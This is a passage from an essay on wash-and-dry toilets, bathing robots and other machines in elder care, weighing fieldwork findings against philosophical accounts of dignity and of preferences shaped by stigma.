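Hansen and Grosen did fieldwork in two Danish elder-care centres and a home-care district between 2015 and 2017. They interviewed 35 employees and managers and followed 17 employees on shift. They met users but did not interview them systematically, so their study is better evidence of how people used the toilets than of what users thought.

One of the home-care users, Elsa, needed a carer to push her to the bathroom and remove her incontinence pad. The carer then left her to use the toilet alone. Elsa had to ask for paper at the end because it hurt to sit through the drying. The machine replaced the carer only for the most intimate part of the visit. Without it, the carer would probably have had to wash Elsa in bed.

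Another user, Agnes, had managed by herself for a long time. Carers said she resented needing help and was hostile towards them, but that their visits were shorter and more pleasant while she could use the washing toilet. When her condition worsened, she needed a toilet chair that did not fit over the washing seat. She then had three visits a day and missed the machine.

Carers also reported that the toilet's water jet missed the right places on very heavy users and could squirt up the backs of very thin ones. Users have to sit in the right position and shift a little for the water to reach them. *The Potential of Wash-and-Dry Toilets to Improve the Toileting Experience* (2005), by Cohen-Mansfield and Biddison, describes an earlier nursing-home trial in which staff also said the toilets left residents partly uncleaned. Residents' mood tended to improve, however, and the bacterial content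 of their urine fell, while it rose in the comparison group.

At the first care centre, staff used the toilets to reduce conflict with residents with dementia, who could find help with toileting offensive and sometimes resisted it. Teaching a resident to use the toilet could take months and sometimes failed. Some people enjoyed the water but it startled others, and staff chose users partly by whether they found it pleasant.

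One resident, Maren, had already begun to wipe herself with paper when a carer persuaded her to let "this smart thing" wash her. The carer showed her how to sit and pressed the button. Maren smiled and said it was fun. Here, though, the machine replaced something she had started to do for herself, and she needed more help from the carer than she would have without the washing.

The second centre had wash-and-dry toilets in all 60 flats, but a researcher saw them used only twice during three shifts. Staff said that two other residents used theirs independently. The number of toilets installed was therefore a poor guide to how much they were used. Many residents had moved in too disabled to operate them, because the municipality now helped people to stay at home for as long as possible. Some carers doubted that the toilets cleaned well. Staff also worked to tight printed schedules and moved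 between residents from day to day, so they had little chance to learn who liked the washing function or to teach anyone to use it.

Washing toilets still have support in Danish municipalities. KL's *Kommunernes Teknologiguide på sundheds- og ældreområdet* (2026), a guide in which municipal employees recommend equipment to other municipalities, lists them as a proven way to improve quality of life. The guide includes only solutions that its contributors consider successful, so it cannot be used to estimate how many installed toilets go unused.

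### Sensor pads and feeding robots

The same guide describes an incontinence pad with a sensor, which the municipality of Assens has used since 2022. The pad records when a person passes urine, and staff use the pattern to plan toilet visits. Assens reports 92 per cent fewer leaks, 25 per cent less time spent on checking and changing pads, washing clothes and dealing with leaks, and better sleep for half of the people assessed. These are the municipality's own results, and the guide does not give the number of users or mention a comparison group. Much as with the bladder sensors in Japan, staff use the device to assess a person's needs and then provide help themselves at a better time.

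Feeding robots have spread slowly. Feeding is not strictly intimate care, but Danish municipalities promoted the robots in the same programme as wash toilets. According to KL, the number of municipalities introducing or using them rose from 5 to 22 between 2014 and 2016. Municipalities bought 96 more robots but put only 34 more into use, a gap KL does not explain in its summary. This would fit the Hong Kong survey, in which people who needed a lot of help leaned towards a human for eating and a robot for bathing, but broken machines or a lack of training could explain it just as well.

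### Being alone or being in charge

A machine can remove a helper from the room, or it can let someone do a task without a helper taking over. These two effects often occur together, but comparing the bathtub in Horsens with the shower in Karlstad nearly separates them. In both places, a machine did most of the washing and carers helped before and after. Carers also controlled the bath in Horsens, while bathers in Karlstad could decide how long to shower and do part of the washing themselves. The people in Karlstad were much more enthusiastic than those in Horsens.

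This suggests that being in charge mattered more to them than being alone. One Karlstad user had worried beforehand about being locked in and wanted staff close by. After the trial, another said it was possible to shower independently "whether someone helps me or not". But the bathtub also left one of its two users damp and the other without her soap, so the difference in enthusiasm may be due to how well each machine worked.

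The toilet users were more divided. Emily and Inga wanted to avoid certain helpers, and Harry and his wife wanted to stop needing each other for this one task. Ellen wanted a person to wash her, on her instructions. Drawing on writing about disability, Dahler notes that care professionals often define independence as doing things without assistance, while many disabled people define it as controlling decisions about their own lives. By the second definition, Ellen can be independent while another person washes her. In *I've become more independent* (Nordic Labour Journal), a recovering wheelchair user in Aarhus said the aids in his flat made him feel almost as if he were back in his own house. They included remote-controlled doors, windows and curtains, which gave him more control without touching his body.

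Nordic users talked more about managing by themselves, while the reasons recorded in Japan have more to do with the helper. The 91-year-old with a sealing toilet could not bear others handling her waste, and the 93-year-old was glad to save the staff trouble. In the Orix Living surveys, the most common reason for accepting a robot was not having to be considerate towards it.

Part of this contrast may come from what the researchers were looking for. Orix Living did not offer independence as a reason, while Dahler set out to study autonomy and Poseidon's maker designed the shower to empower its users. Tsui, Baggett and Chiang (2025), in *Exploring Embodiment Form Factors of a Home-Helper Robot*, describe both motives in Japan. They write that older Japanese people especially do not want to be a burden, and also want to do things for themselves for as long as possible to keep up their physical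 and mental skills. Their own focus groups were about imaginary robots that help people stand up and move about, so they do not show whether the same motives apply to washing.

Both motives appear in Sweden too. Before trying the shower, one of the Karlstad users looked forward to not having to ask for help. This user may have wanted to spare the carers, avoid being hurried by them or regain a skill. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher would have to offer the same person both a machine that a carer operates and a carer who follows the person's own pace, which none of the Nordic studies did.

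## What dignity means when a machine gives the care

Ellen, the blind Danish woman who insisted that an assistant wash her every morning, might have said that her dignity was at stake. So might the 91-year-old Japanese woman who could not bear anyone else handling her waste. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, found that writers on ethics also cite the same values, including privacy, independence and quality of care, both for and against robots. SHERPA's *Dignity, Robots and Care for the Elderly*, from a European project on the ethics of AI, describes dignity as a lens that some people find promising and others find confusing. Much of the confusion arises because "dignity" has several senses.

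### Senses of dignity

The word "dignity" once referred mainly to rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was not an established term for a worth that all people share until about 1830 to 1850. That use was normal by 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Philosophers often use the German name *Menschenwürde* for this equal worth, which nobody can lose through illness, incontinence or other people's cruelty.

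Equal worth gives everyone a claim to decent care, but it is little help in choosing between a nurse and a wash-and-dry toilet, since neither can change a person's worth. *Demands of dignity* (2019) connects equal worth to practice by distinguishing a person's equal standing, which never changes, from how well her self-respect, her living conditions and other people's conduct fit that standing. On this account, a care home that leaves a resident in a wet bed does not reduce her worth, but it fails to treat her as her worth requires.

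The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt added three kinds of dignity that can rise and fall. According to *Dignity in long term care* (Kane and de Vries, 2016), dignity of merit comes from a person's status, dignity of moral stature from her own conduct, and dignity of identity from who she is as a person. Other people and outside events can change dignity of identity, and Nordenfelt thought that illness and old age could damage it too. In *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014), Amanda Sharkey considers it the most important kind for care robots, because it includes people's self-respect and their sense of being whole persons with a past and a future.

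Jacobson (2009), in *A taxonomy of dignity*, drew on the literature and 64 interviews, mostly in Toronto, with people on the margins of society, people who provide services to them, and human-rights workers. She separates human dignity, the equal worth described above, from social dignity, which arises between people. Social dignity has two parts. Dignity-of-self is self-respect and a sense of one's own worth. Dignity-in-relation is the respect other people show in how they behave.

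| Sense | Can someone lose it? | What a machine for intimate care might change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal worth | No | Only whether others act in keeping with it |
| Dignity of merit | Yes | Whether a retired head nurse must accept help from untrained staff |
| Dignity of identity | Yes | Whether she controls what happens to her or feels handled like an object |
| Dignity-of-self | Yes | Whether anyone sees and touches her private body |
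| Dignity-in-relation | Yes | Whether anyone greets her, listens to her and notices that she is upset |

When a robot bathes a resident with no carer in the room, nobody sees her naked, but nobody asks how she slept either. People who argue that robots protect dignity are usually thinking of her privacy (dignity-of-self), while those who argue that robots violate it are usually thinking of the missing human attention (dignity-in-relation). Both can be right, since they mean different things by dignity, but they also disagree about whether she can do without a carer's attention in the bathroom if she gets it elsewhere, and whether care homes would really provide it.

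Two British cases that Amanda Sharkey cites show how differently people use the word "dignity". Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke, said living with dignity meant knowing she had the help she needed to use the toilet at night. She lost her appeal against a decision to deny her a night-time carer. Jeanette Maitland said the council had violated her husband's right to dignity because 106 different carers had visited him in the year before he died.

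Some bioethicists would abandon the term "dignity". Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. That definition may be enough for people who can make their own decisions, but it is harder to apply to someone with advanced dementia, who can decide very little but can still be treated well or badly by carers.

### The argument that machines can protect dignity

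Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, take over Jacobson's two kinds of social dignity and use them to argue for machines in a limited set of tasks. Their argument has five steps:

1. People normally use the toilet, wash and dress alone, because they have learned to do these things in private.
2. Being alone helps them keep their self-respect, so another person's presence or help can infringe their dignity-of-self, at least if they are not used to it.
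3. A machine is a tool and not a person, so using one is closer to doing the task alone.
4. A machine can therefore protect dignity-of-self when someone would otherwise need a human helper for such a task.
5. The machine must not leave the person more isolated. People should mostly keep doing the tasks that are not private in this way, such as hairdressing, medical examinations and help with eating.

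Felber and colleagues conclude that such machines are desirable as well as permissible. They expect carers to benefit too, through less embarrassment, less sexual harassment by the people they wash, and more time for conversation.

The assumption about privacy is more likely to hold for toileting than for bathing. Many older Japanese people have bathed with others in public baths and hot springs all their lives. In the Hong Kong survey, people who needed a lot of help leaned towards a robot for bathing but had almost no preference about dressing, although Felber and colleagues count both as private. They also acknowledge that people can get used to help, as Anna in Denmark had after 30 years of home care.

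Comparing the machine to a tool works for a toilet seat, but less well for a humanoid robot with cameras or a remote operator. Felber and colleagues recommend machines that do not look human, protect well against data theft, and always let users start and stop them. The robot bathtub in Horsens would not meet the last recommendation, however much privacy it gave, because its control panel is out of the bather's reach.

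They acknowledge that the technology they have in mind does not exist. It would lift a frail woman out of bed, help her onto the toilet, let her clean herself and put her back to bed. Existing devices reduce the time a carer sees her undressed but usually do not eliminate it.

A more basic difficulty is that the two kinds of social dignity are hard to separate. Felber and colleagues say that using machines for private tasks would not affect dignity-in-relation. But Jacobson puts privacy under dignity-in-relation, as part of a person's autonomy, and puts only the body under dignity-of-self. The two kinds also affect each other. *Dignity in mental health care* (2026) notes that people's self-respect can depend on whether others respect them. If a carer spends the morning wash asking a resident about her grandchildren, replacing the carer with a machine removes some of the respect that supports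 the resident's self-respect.

Felber and colleagues also argue that social dignity is a better guide than well-being, capabilities or autonomy. They say that well-being alone might justify keeping frail people blissful on heroin until they die, and that autonomy is little help with people who have dementia, because others often assume they have no autonomy. They say social dignity avoids this problem because a person with dementia has the same dignity as any other adult. But that is true only of dignity in the sense of equal worth, which they had set aside because machines cannot affect it. A person with dementia can have much less social dignity than other adults if the people around her ignore her.

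Social dignity is not always more decisive than the capabilities approach either. In one example from Felber and colleagues, a woman buys her grandmother a Pepper robot and then visits less often, though the visits may become more enjoyable. They find the capabilities approach inconclusive here, but conclude that social dignity supports using the robot because it helps to maintain the relationship. However, the example leaves it uncertain whether the robot does this. Their argument is more convincing for a toilet than for a companion robot, because the toilet takes over something people would rather do alone.

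### Recognition by another person

Sparrow and Sparrow (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006) argue that washing an older person is also a way of keeping her company. They point out that many frail people have regular contact only with those who lift, shower, dress and feed them or clean their rooms. They cite Australian statistics showing that older people who live alone spend more than 79 per cent of their waking time by themselves. They accept machines that help staff to lift or turn someone, as long as staff numbers and hours of care do not fall.

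Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that carrying out someone's wishes differs from taking them seriously. When a resident tells a cleaner where she wants her chair, another person gives weight to her opinion. A robot could move the chair to the same place, but they doubt she would feel she had exercised her autonomy, because nobody would have listened to her.

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) turns this into a theory of what makes a life go well. Recognition means having relationships in which others acknowledge us as particular people and valued members of a community. Respect means that others give our aims the same weight as their own. An insult denies someone recognition, and an assault denies them respect. Sparrow argues that only people can give recognition or respect.

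Sparrow tests the theory by imagining a nursing home with no human staff, where a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes the residents. They are happy, and some believe their robots are good company. Sparrow thinks they are still badly off because they lack recognition and respect, whether or not they know it. Anyone who thinks that only a person's own experience can make her life better or worse will disagree. But many people would share Sparrow's unease, and looking only at the residents' happiness does not explain why.

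The theory shows that people need recognition to live a good life, but not that they need it every time they wash. A healthy woman of 60 who showers alone is not deprived of recognition. If a machine lets her keep washing without another person's help at 85, she loses nothing she had when she showered alone. Sparrow accepts that people may prefer machines for bathing and dressing because human help embarrasses them. If they choose freely, others respect them by honouring the choice, though Sparrow still regards the missing recognition as a loss.

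That loss depends on how much other company she has. A carer's company in the bathroom is easy to give up for someone who has breakfast with friends and a daughter who visits, but not for someone whose only visitor comes to wash her. Felber and colleagues also argue that if a person needs human help only with private tasks, giving those tasks to machines would isolate her further. In that case, the fifth step of their argument rules out the conclusion unless someone arranges other visits.

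### Being handled like an object

One of the six concerns about robot care in *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) is that people may feel more objectified and less in control. Amanda Sharkey gives the examples of a robot moving people without their permission, dealing with them without knowing their names or preferences, or carrying them like babies. But she thinks a robot could also increase people's self-respect by giving them more control and making them less dependent on others.

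A machine's inability to tell a person from an object does not by itself make its care undignified. A stairlift cannot tell the difference either, yet people who operate their own stairlift rarely feel treated as objects. Human carers can also treat someone as an object. In 2012 the BBC broadcast hidden-camera film of Maria Worroll, a care-home resident with Alzheimer's disease and arthritis. Staff washed her without speaking to her, pulled her about roughly and slapped her.

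Her treatment was objectifying because nobody paid attention to what she felt or wanted. A machine that starts on the staff's timetable and continues when the person flinches has the same fault, while a toilet that she starts and stops herself does not. So the objection is a reason to ask who controls a machine and whether anyone will notice distress, but it does not count against machines in general.

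Sparrow and Sparrow make a separate objection about deception. They argue that if a robot makes people happy by leading them to believe it cares about them, whoever put it there is manipulating them, even with good intentions. This is a serious objection to some companion robots, but it doesn't apply to a wash-and-dry seat, which gives no impression of caring. It would apply to a bathing robot that spoke soothingly to a frightened resident who took it for a person.

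Amanda Sharkey looks for a way to assess robots without first settling what dignity is. She uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which asks what people are really able to do and be. Nussbaum holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of ten central capabilities. Sharkey finds that robots could either expand or restrict frail people's access to these capabilities. She thinks the approach has advantages over other accounts of dignity, but that researchers would need to adapt it to late life and gather more evidence.

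Affiliation, one of Nussbaum's capabilities, includes both living with and toward others and having the social basis for self-respect without humiliation. A toilet that a woman can use alone may protect her from humiliation but also leave her with less company. The approach requires an adequate level of both, so a care home could not make up for leaving her alone all day by giving her excellent privacy. Felber and colleagues complain that the approach does not settle whether contact with a robot counts as social interaction. That question matters for Pepper but hardly for a toilet, which isn't meant to provide company.

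### What is good about human care

Mihailov and Wangmo's Swiss interviews included a woman who would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of carers. Mihailov and Wangmo reply that critics of care robots idealise human contact. They argue that "humanness" is a dual character concept, one that both describes and sets a standard. "Father" is another such concept, because a man can be a child's biological father and still, in a different sense, be no father to the child if he gives no love or guidance.

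In the same way, a carer is human in the descriptive sense however she behaves. Empathy is typical of human beings, but so is judging others by their smell, appearance and speech. We therefore can't tell whether care will be humane just from knowing that a person will do the washing. Mihailov and Wangmo add that a machine's lack of human traits can be an advantage. A machine will not be disgusted by a soiled bed, or lose patience when someone with dementia keeps asking the same question.

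They also distinguish reduced contact from emotional neglect. In Romanian orphanages under Ceaușescu, nobody held, played with or talked to the children, who developed symptoms similar to those of severe intellectual disability. This shows that people need some contact, but not that every reduction does harm. Some interviewees suggested that close relationships matter most, in which case an impersonal visit from a busy nurse might add little.

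This only partly answers Sparrow and Sparrow, who object to reducing contact that is "often already minimal". Both sides agree that people need some minimum of contact, but neither says how much. They mainly disagree about how close older people already are to that minimum, which varies from person to person. Harry in Denmark lost little company when he stopped needing his wife to wipe him, since she still lived with him.

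Mihailov and Wangmo also tend to compare human carers who fail with machines that work, but real machines leave people damp, miss the right spot and break down. Bad human care is also not the norm. Amanda Sharkey cites a 2012–13 report by England's care regulator, which found poor care in about one case in ten and staff treating people with dignity and respect in the rest. Inspectors may miss poor care that a hidden camera would record, but the human alternative to a machine will still often be a decent carer.

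### Dependence without indignity

Arguments for machine caregivers often assume that needing help is undignified in itself. Jacobson's interviewees seemed to agree. They described being forced to rely on others for basic needs as a violation of dignity, and self-sufficiency as a way to protect it.

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities who needs help with all her daily activities. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that dependence is a normal part of every human life, in infancy, in illness and often in old age, and that a just society supports both those who need care and those who give it. On this view, a woman does not lose her dignity when she can no longer wipe herself. If she feels degraded, it may be because of how others regard people who need help. A society that prizes independence too highly makes that feeling worse for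 people who will never be independent again.

Jacobson and Kittay can both be right, because Jacobson recorded how people experience dependence, while Kittay argues about what it means for a person's worth. Jacobson's interviewees also spoke of being *forced* to depend on others, and many had poor experiences of the services they relied on. Elaine McDonald asked for more human help and thought being refused it was the indignity.

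*A response to Nordenfelt's 'Varieties of Dignity'* helps to explain why dependence and humiliation are easy to confuse. It suggests that humiliating acts attack abilities that people develop as embodied, social beings. Continence is one of the first such abilities a child learns, so a carer's sigh over a wet bed hurts far more than one over a dropped spoon. But the humiliation comes from the sigh, and another carer could change the same bed without humiliating anyone.

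For *Bathing* (2000), the British sociologist Julia Twigg interviewed older and disabled people who had help with washing at home, and the workers who helped them. She noted that the bather is naked while the helper is dressed and usually younger, which gives the helper power even if she is kind. A bath can also be one of the few physical pleasures left to an old person, which services concerned only with hygiene tend to overlook.

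A carer can reduce some of this imbalance without a machine by keeping most of the body covered, looking away, handing over the flannel and letting the bather decide when to get out. These measures weaken the claim that only machines can protect dignity, though they do not make it wrong to prefer one. Kittay's argument also gives municipalities a reason to be careful about how they promote wash toilets, because saying that a toilet gives people their dignity back implies that those who still need a carer to wash them have none.

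### Three hard cases

Suppose a machine washes a woman with advanced dementia who no longer recognises her family and cannot work a button. Her worth is still equal to everyone else's. But Felber and colleagues' argument gives little support for using the machine, because by their standard she should be able to start and stop it, and she cannot. It is also unclear whether she would feel more private. Some people feel shame far into dementia, but she may not understand what the machine is, and being alone with it could frighten her.

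Sparrow would say that a person with dementia needs recognition even if she cannot tell whether she is getting it. The care staff in *Dignity-Preserving Dementia Care in Old Age Homes in Nepal* similarly believed that every person with dementia has dignity simply by being human, and this belief shaped how they treated residents. Even someone who doesn't accept all of Sparrow's theory can want a person in the room, because somebody has to see from her face that the water is too hot.

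When a carer is present, there may still be reasons other than privacy to use the machine with a resident. Its warm water may upset her less than a stranger's hand, as staff at one Danish centre found with some residents who resisted help on the toilet. Staff would have to watch how she reacts each time and stop if she is distressed. If she is just as calm with a carer's hands, the machine adds nothing to her dignity.

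In another home, a fully aware resident can choose between a gentle machine and a carer who despises her. She should have the machine today. Mihailov and Wangmo are plainly right about this, because a carer who sneers at her gives her neither recognition nor respect. But the comparison shows only that the machine is better than abuse. Sparrow notes that people widely regard such conduct by carers as a moral failing. A manager who responds only by installing a machine does not correct that failing.

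A machine may not keep a contemptuous carer away from a resident, since the same carer might still undress her and bring her lunch. Jacobson found that violations of dignity are more likely where staff are under stress, resources are short and one person has much more power than the other. A machine that relieved the staff might reduce the contempt a little, but it would not help a resident whom the carer despises for being old.

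The hardest case for the critics is a resident who likes her kind, skilled and unhurried carer but still cannot bear to be washed by her. The carer does not humiliate her or treat her as an object, and gives her all the recognition that Sparrow could ask for. Schönmann and colleagues note that help with hygiene can feel shameful because it draws another person's attention to intimate bodily functions and perhaps to a loss of control over them. The carer's kindness does not remove this shame, and may make it worse if the resident cares what the carer thinks of her.

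Felber and colleagues' argument applies best to this resident. A wash-and-dry seat, if she can operate it, would spare her the one part of the day she dreads, and she could still enjoy the carer's company over coffee. The carer might first try covering her with a towel or letting her do more of the washing, but only if she is willing. Insisting on washing her by hand for the sake of recognition would be odd, since recognising her as a particular person includes noticing that she hates it.

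Kittay might rightly tell the resident that she has nothing to be ashamed of, but the resident could agree and still want to be alone.

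## When a preference for a machine comes from stigma

A resident can want to be alone in the bathroom without thinking any less of herself. But another resident may want the machine because she has come to believe that an adult who can't clean herself is disgusting and has no right to a carer's time. Many people would hesitate to take her wish at face value. Their argument has four steps:

1. Her preference for the machine rests on shame.
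2. Her shame comes from stigma about old age, incontinence or dependence.
3. A preference that comes from stigma does not show what is good for the person who has it.
4. Her preference should therefore carry less weight when others decide how to care for her.

The argument has some force. If a patient turned down painkillers because he thought people like him did not deserve them, a good doctor would not simply record that he preferred the pain. But the first two steps are claims about a particular person, and many people who ask for a machine have other reasons. The third step is only partly true, and the fourth does not follow from the true part.

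### Four preferences that look alike

Suppose four residents of a care home all say they would rather have a machine wash them than a member of staff.

| Reason | What the resident thinks | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modesty | "I have never liked undressing in front of people" | More cover, or a helper of her own sex |
| Internalised contempt | "Someone who needs this is hardly an adult" | Ceasing to look down on dependence |
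| Avoidance of poor care | "They are rough and always in a hurry" | Better care |
| Prejudice | "I don't want one of those people touching me" | A carer from another group |

The first two steps of the argument are true only of the resident with internalised contempt. The modest resident is embarrassed, but that does not involve a low opinion of herself. Mihailov and Wangmo quote someone who would rather have a robot's help with dressing in old age than appear naked in front of a nurse. Many healthy thirty-year-olds would feel the same way about being naked in front of a stranger.

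Staff may mistake modesty for aggression if they don't know why a resident resists care. *The Experiences of People From Ethnic Minority Backgrounds Living in Care Homes*, a review of interview studies, includes the case of a woman who hit out at staff during personal care. Her family explained that she did not like taking her clothes off in front of people.

Modesty differs from contempt for dependence in that it does not rank people. People learn both from those around them, so a social origin does not distinguish the two. A modest woman thinks an athlete is entitled to as much privacy as she is. A woman who has absorbed the stigma is likely to look down on other residents who wear pads as well as on herself, and carers could listen for this.

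The resident who wants to avoid poor care may feel no shame. Her preference is a complaint about the staff, and discounting it would mean ignoring the complaint. One person can also have several of these reasons at once. Inga, in Denmark, objected both to the wait for a home-care assistant and to men from other ethnic backgrounds.

### Same-sex care and refused carers

Many older people care about the sex of the person who washes them. Hajek, Lehnert and colleagues (2017), in *Who should take care of me?*, surveyed 1,006 people aged 65 and over in Germany by telephone and asked what mattered to them in a professional carer. Having a carer of their own sex was important to 35.7 per cent of respondents, including 53 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men. The share was higher among respondents with an officially assessed need for care (31 of 60) than among the rest, but the difference was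 not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for sex, age and other factors.

A request for a carer of the same sex is usually a matter of modesty, but it can also express a prejudice, for example that men make bad nurses. One way to tell is by which tasks the request covers. *Care preferences of older migrants and minority ethnic groups*, a review, found six studies in which older people, including Chinese Americans, African Americans and Pakistani women in Norway, wanted staff of their own sex. In one of the Norwegian studies, the professional's sex mattered when care involved touch or intimacy. A woman who wants a woman to wash her but will take tablets from a man is objecting to exposure. Modesty can't explain her request if she refuses the tablets from him too.

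Some people choose a carer to protect themselves from other people's prejudice. *Inequalities in older LGBT people's health and care needs*, a review of British research, reports that older lesbians tended to be more concerned about a home carer's gender, and older gay men about the carer's sexuality. A gay man who asks for a gay carer may want to be sure that the person undressing him does not despise him for being gay.

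A female carer may therefore be a good alternative for many women who say they would prefer a machine, and care homes can often provide one because most care workers are women. Men who mind women washing them seem to be a small group, but they are harder to help because there are few male carers. A machine may offer them more than it offers most women. The German figure for men could be too low, though, because most of the respondents had never needed anyone to wash them.

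Some residents refuse a caregiver because of ethnic origin, not embarrassment about being seen naked. Ulusoy and Schablon (2020), in *Discrimination in In-Patient Geriatric Care*, interviewed 24 employees of Turkish background at four care homes in Hamburg and Bremen. Twenty had experienced or witnessed residents discriminating against staff because of their origin. Residents insulted them or refused their help with remarks such as "Go away, you're a foreigner". One resident did not speak to a nursing assistant for two years, which embarrassment about nakedness would not explain.

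The interviews do not show how common such residents are, and the four homes may not be typical. *Racism and Discrimination Experiences Among Staff in Long Term Care Homes* (Nerayo, Travers and Wagner, 2023) gives early results from an American survey. Many of the first 113 nursing assistants and vocational nurses to respond had experienced no racism from residents with dementia.

The German employees mostly dealt with a refusal by leaving the room for a while, and some handed the resident over to a colleague. Some recommended that managers consider a resident's wish for a native German nurse when scheduling shifts, to spare both residents and staff. Others suggested that staff and residents get to know each other over lunch before any intimate care. Several blamed the hostility on a lack of earlier contact with foreigners. If they are right, meeting over lunch might reduce it, but Ulusoy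 and Schablon did not test this.

Requests about culture are harder to judge. In Hajek and colleagues' survey, 54.2 per cent wanted a carer with the same cultural background and 76.5 per cent wanted one who spoke very good German. A frail person has a practical reason to want a carer who understands her. A shared background might also help with food, prayer or conversation, but asking for one might be a polite way of asking for a white carer.

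If a resident asks for a machine because she is prejudiced against some of the staff, the care home learns very little about her view of machines. It would misunderstand what she wants if it counted her as a supporter of robot care.

### Sour grapes

Preferences that come from stigma resemble what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options or to a low view of what others owe them. The standard account is Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A society that judges its arrangements only by whether people get what they want will find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

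The same can happen in a care home. A resident who has given up hope of a regular carer may decide that human help was never any good. A manager who looks only at satisfaction scores will then see no reason to provide a regular carer.

In an essay, Elster describes adaptive preference formation as a process that people do not notice in themselves. It happens because wanting what one can't have is hard to live with. Unlike a learned preference, an adaptive preference tends to change back when a person's old circumstances return. The process also differs from deliberately making the best of things, which means trying to see the good in what one has. People with adaptive preferences usually run down what they lack instead.

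By these standards, many of the people who liked their machines did not have sour grapes. Emily, the former nurse in Denmark, rejected home-care assistants but would apparently have welcomed nurses, whom the municipality was not sending. Elster treats such unmet wants as evidence that a person has not simply adjusted her wishes to what is available.

Elster's account, in which people devalue what they can't have, also does not quite fit internalised contempt. A woman who thinks she isn't worth a carer's time may still believe that carers are wonderful.

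### What a preference is for

Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) treats an adjusted preference as a problem only if it leaves people wanting something they should not want, such as a life without one of the central capabilities. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) explains that Nussbaum does not think the process of adjustment matters most. Someone who gives up a childhood dream of becoming the world's best opera singer, for example, may adjust without noticing and is often better off for it.

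A woman who wants a wash-and-dry toilet is not giving up any of these capabilities, since her health, bodily integrity and relationships can all be as good as before. If she wanted a machine so that nobody would ever have to visit her again, she would be giving up affiliation, and Nussbaum would have grounds to question that preference. Both preferences might come from the same shame, so on this view we can't tell whether a preference is good for her just from knowing that it comes from stigma.

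Serene Khader developed a third account for women living in poverty. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a three-part definition. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and we believe she might change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions. A preference for a machine in the bathroom will often not meet the first part of this definition, because a person washed by a machine can still flourish.

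Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make when they diagnose adaptive preferences, all of them easy to make in elder care. They may mistake a choice between bad options for a real preference, as when a resident picks the machine over a carer who hurts her. They may miss a trade-off, as when a father gives up his daughter's company at night so that she can sleep. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living for deprivation, as when a sociable nurse sees neglect in a man who has kept to himself for eighty years and likes it that way.

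The reviewer objects that if a person is choosing sensibly under bad conditions, nothing is wrong with her preference and there is no reason to call it adaptive. This seems right for the resident with the rough carer. "Conditional preference" is a better name, because her preference would change as soon as her options did, even if her values stayed the same.

### Barnes's warning

Elizabeth Barnes raised a more serious worry in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Many disabled people say they like their lives as they are. According to Begon, Barnes argued that Nussbaum's approach would have to treat these people as unreliable, because it counts disability as lacking a basic good and assumes nobody could sensibly be content without one. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought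 it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

Older people who need intimate care face the same risk. A professional may assume that life with incontinence is miserable, and conclude that a woman who says she is content with her toilet and her privacy must be fooling herself. That conclusion uses the stigma as evidence against her. It is also convenient for the professional, because nothing she says can count in her favour.

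But Barnes does not defend every preference. As Begon describes her view, Barnes distinguishes influences that are part of who a person is, such as her disability or sexuality, from outside influences such as social wrongs, and thinks we may distrust preferences that come from outside influences of this kind. Stigma is clearly one. The warning therefore applies to people who assume that an incontinent person's preference must come from stigma, but it is less help to someone whose preference really does.

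However, disabled people have reason to be wary of others making that judgement. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that whether one is rational depends on how the person herself appraises it. A resident who says, "I know it's silly to be ashamed, but I am, and I like having the toilet to myself," has considered her preference and kept it. If she instead says, "I wish I could let them help me," her own appraisal gives a carer some reason to offer help again on another day.

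### Good for her, or owed to her

Begon offers the most useful way to resolve the third step. A preference can be a poor guide to what is good for a person but still a reliable guide to what justice entitles them to, or the reverse.

Begon's example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. The widows were used to having less. A government that relied on these answers would have spent its money on the men. Yet a widow who gave her food to her children may have been doing what she thought best, perhaps because she loved them or because they would look after her later. Her contentment could accurately reflect her own interests in a bad situation without being evidence that widows needed less food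 or medicine.

The same distinction applies to a woman who prefers a machine because she is ashamed. Her preference may be a good guide to what will make tonight bearable, but it is poor evidence that she, or anyone else, can do without a kind and unhurried carer, especially if she has never had one. Begon suggests that when we decide what people are entitled to, we should distrust their rejection of an important opportunity if they formed that preference without ever having had the opportunity. This doesn't require judging the woman irrational.

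The third step is therefore right if it means that a municipality cannot work out from her choice how much human care to pay for, but wrong if it means that the machine is bad for her.

### A short menu and a full one

An example with invented numbers shows how a preference can depend on what is on offer. Three women rate, from 0 to 10, how comfortable they would feel with each of four ways of washing. Clara rates them twice, before she has a regular carer and after a month with one.

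| Option | Ruth | Birgit | Clara, before | Clara, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed stranger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Familiar carer of her chosen sex | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Machine with a person nearby | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine alone | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose their care home offers only a choice between the rushed stranger and the machine alone. All three women choose the machine, so the home can truthfully report that every resident it asked preferred the machine to a person.

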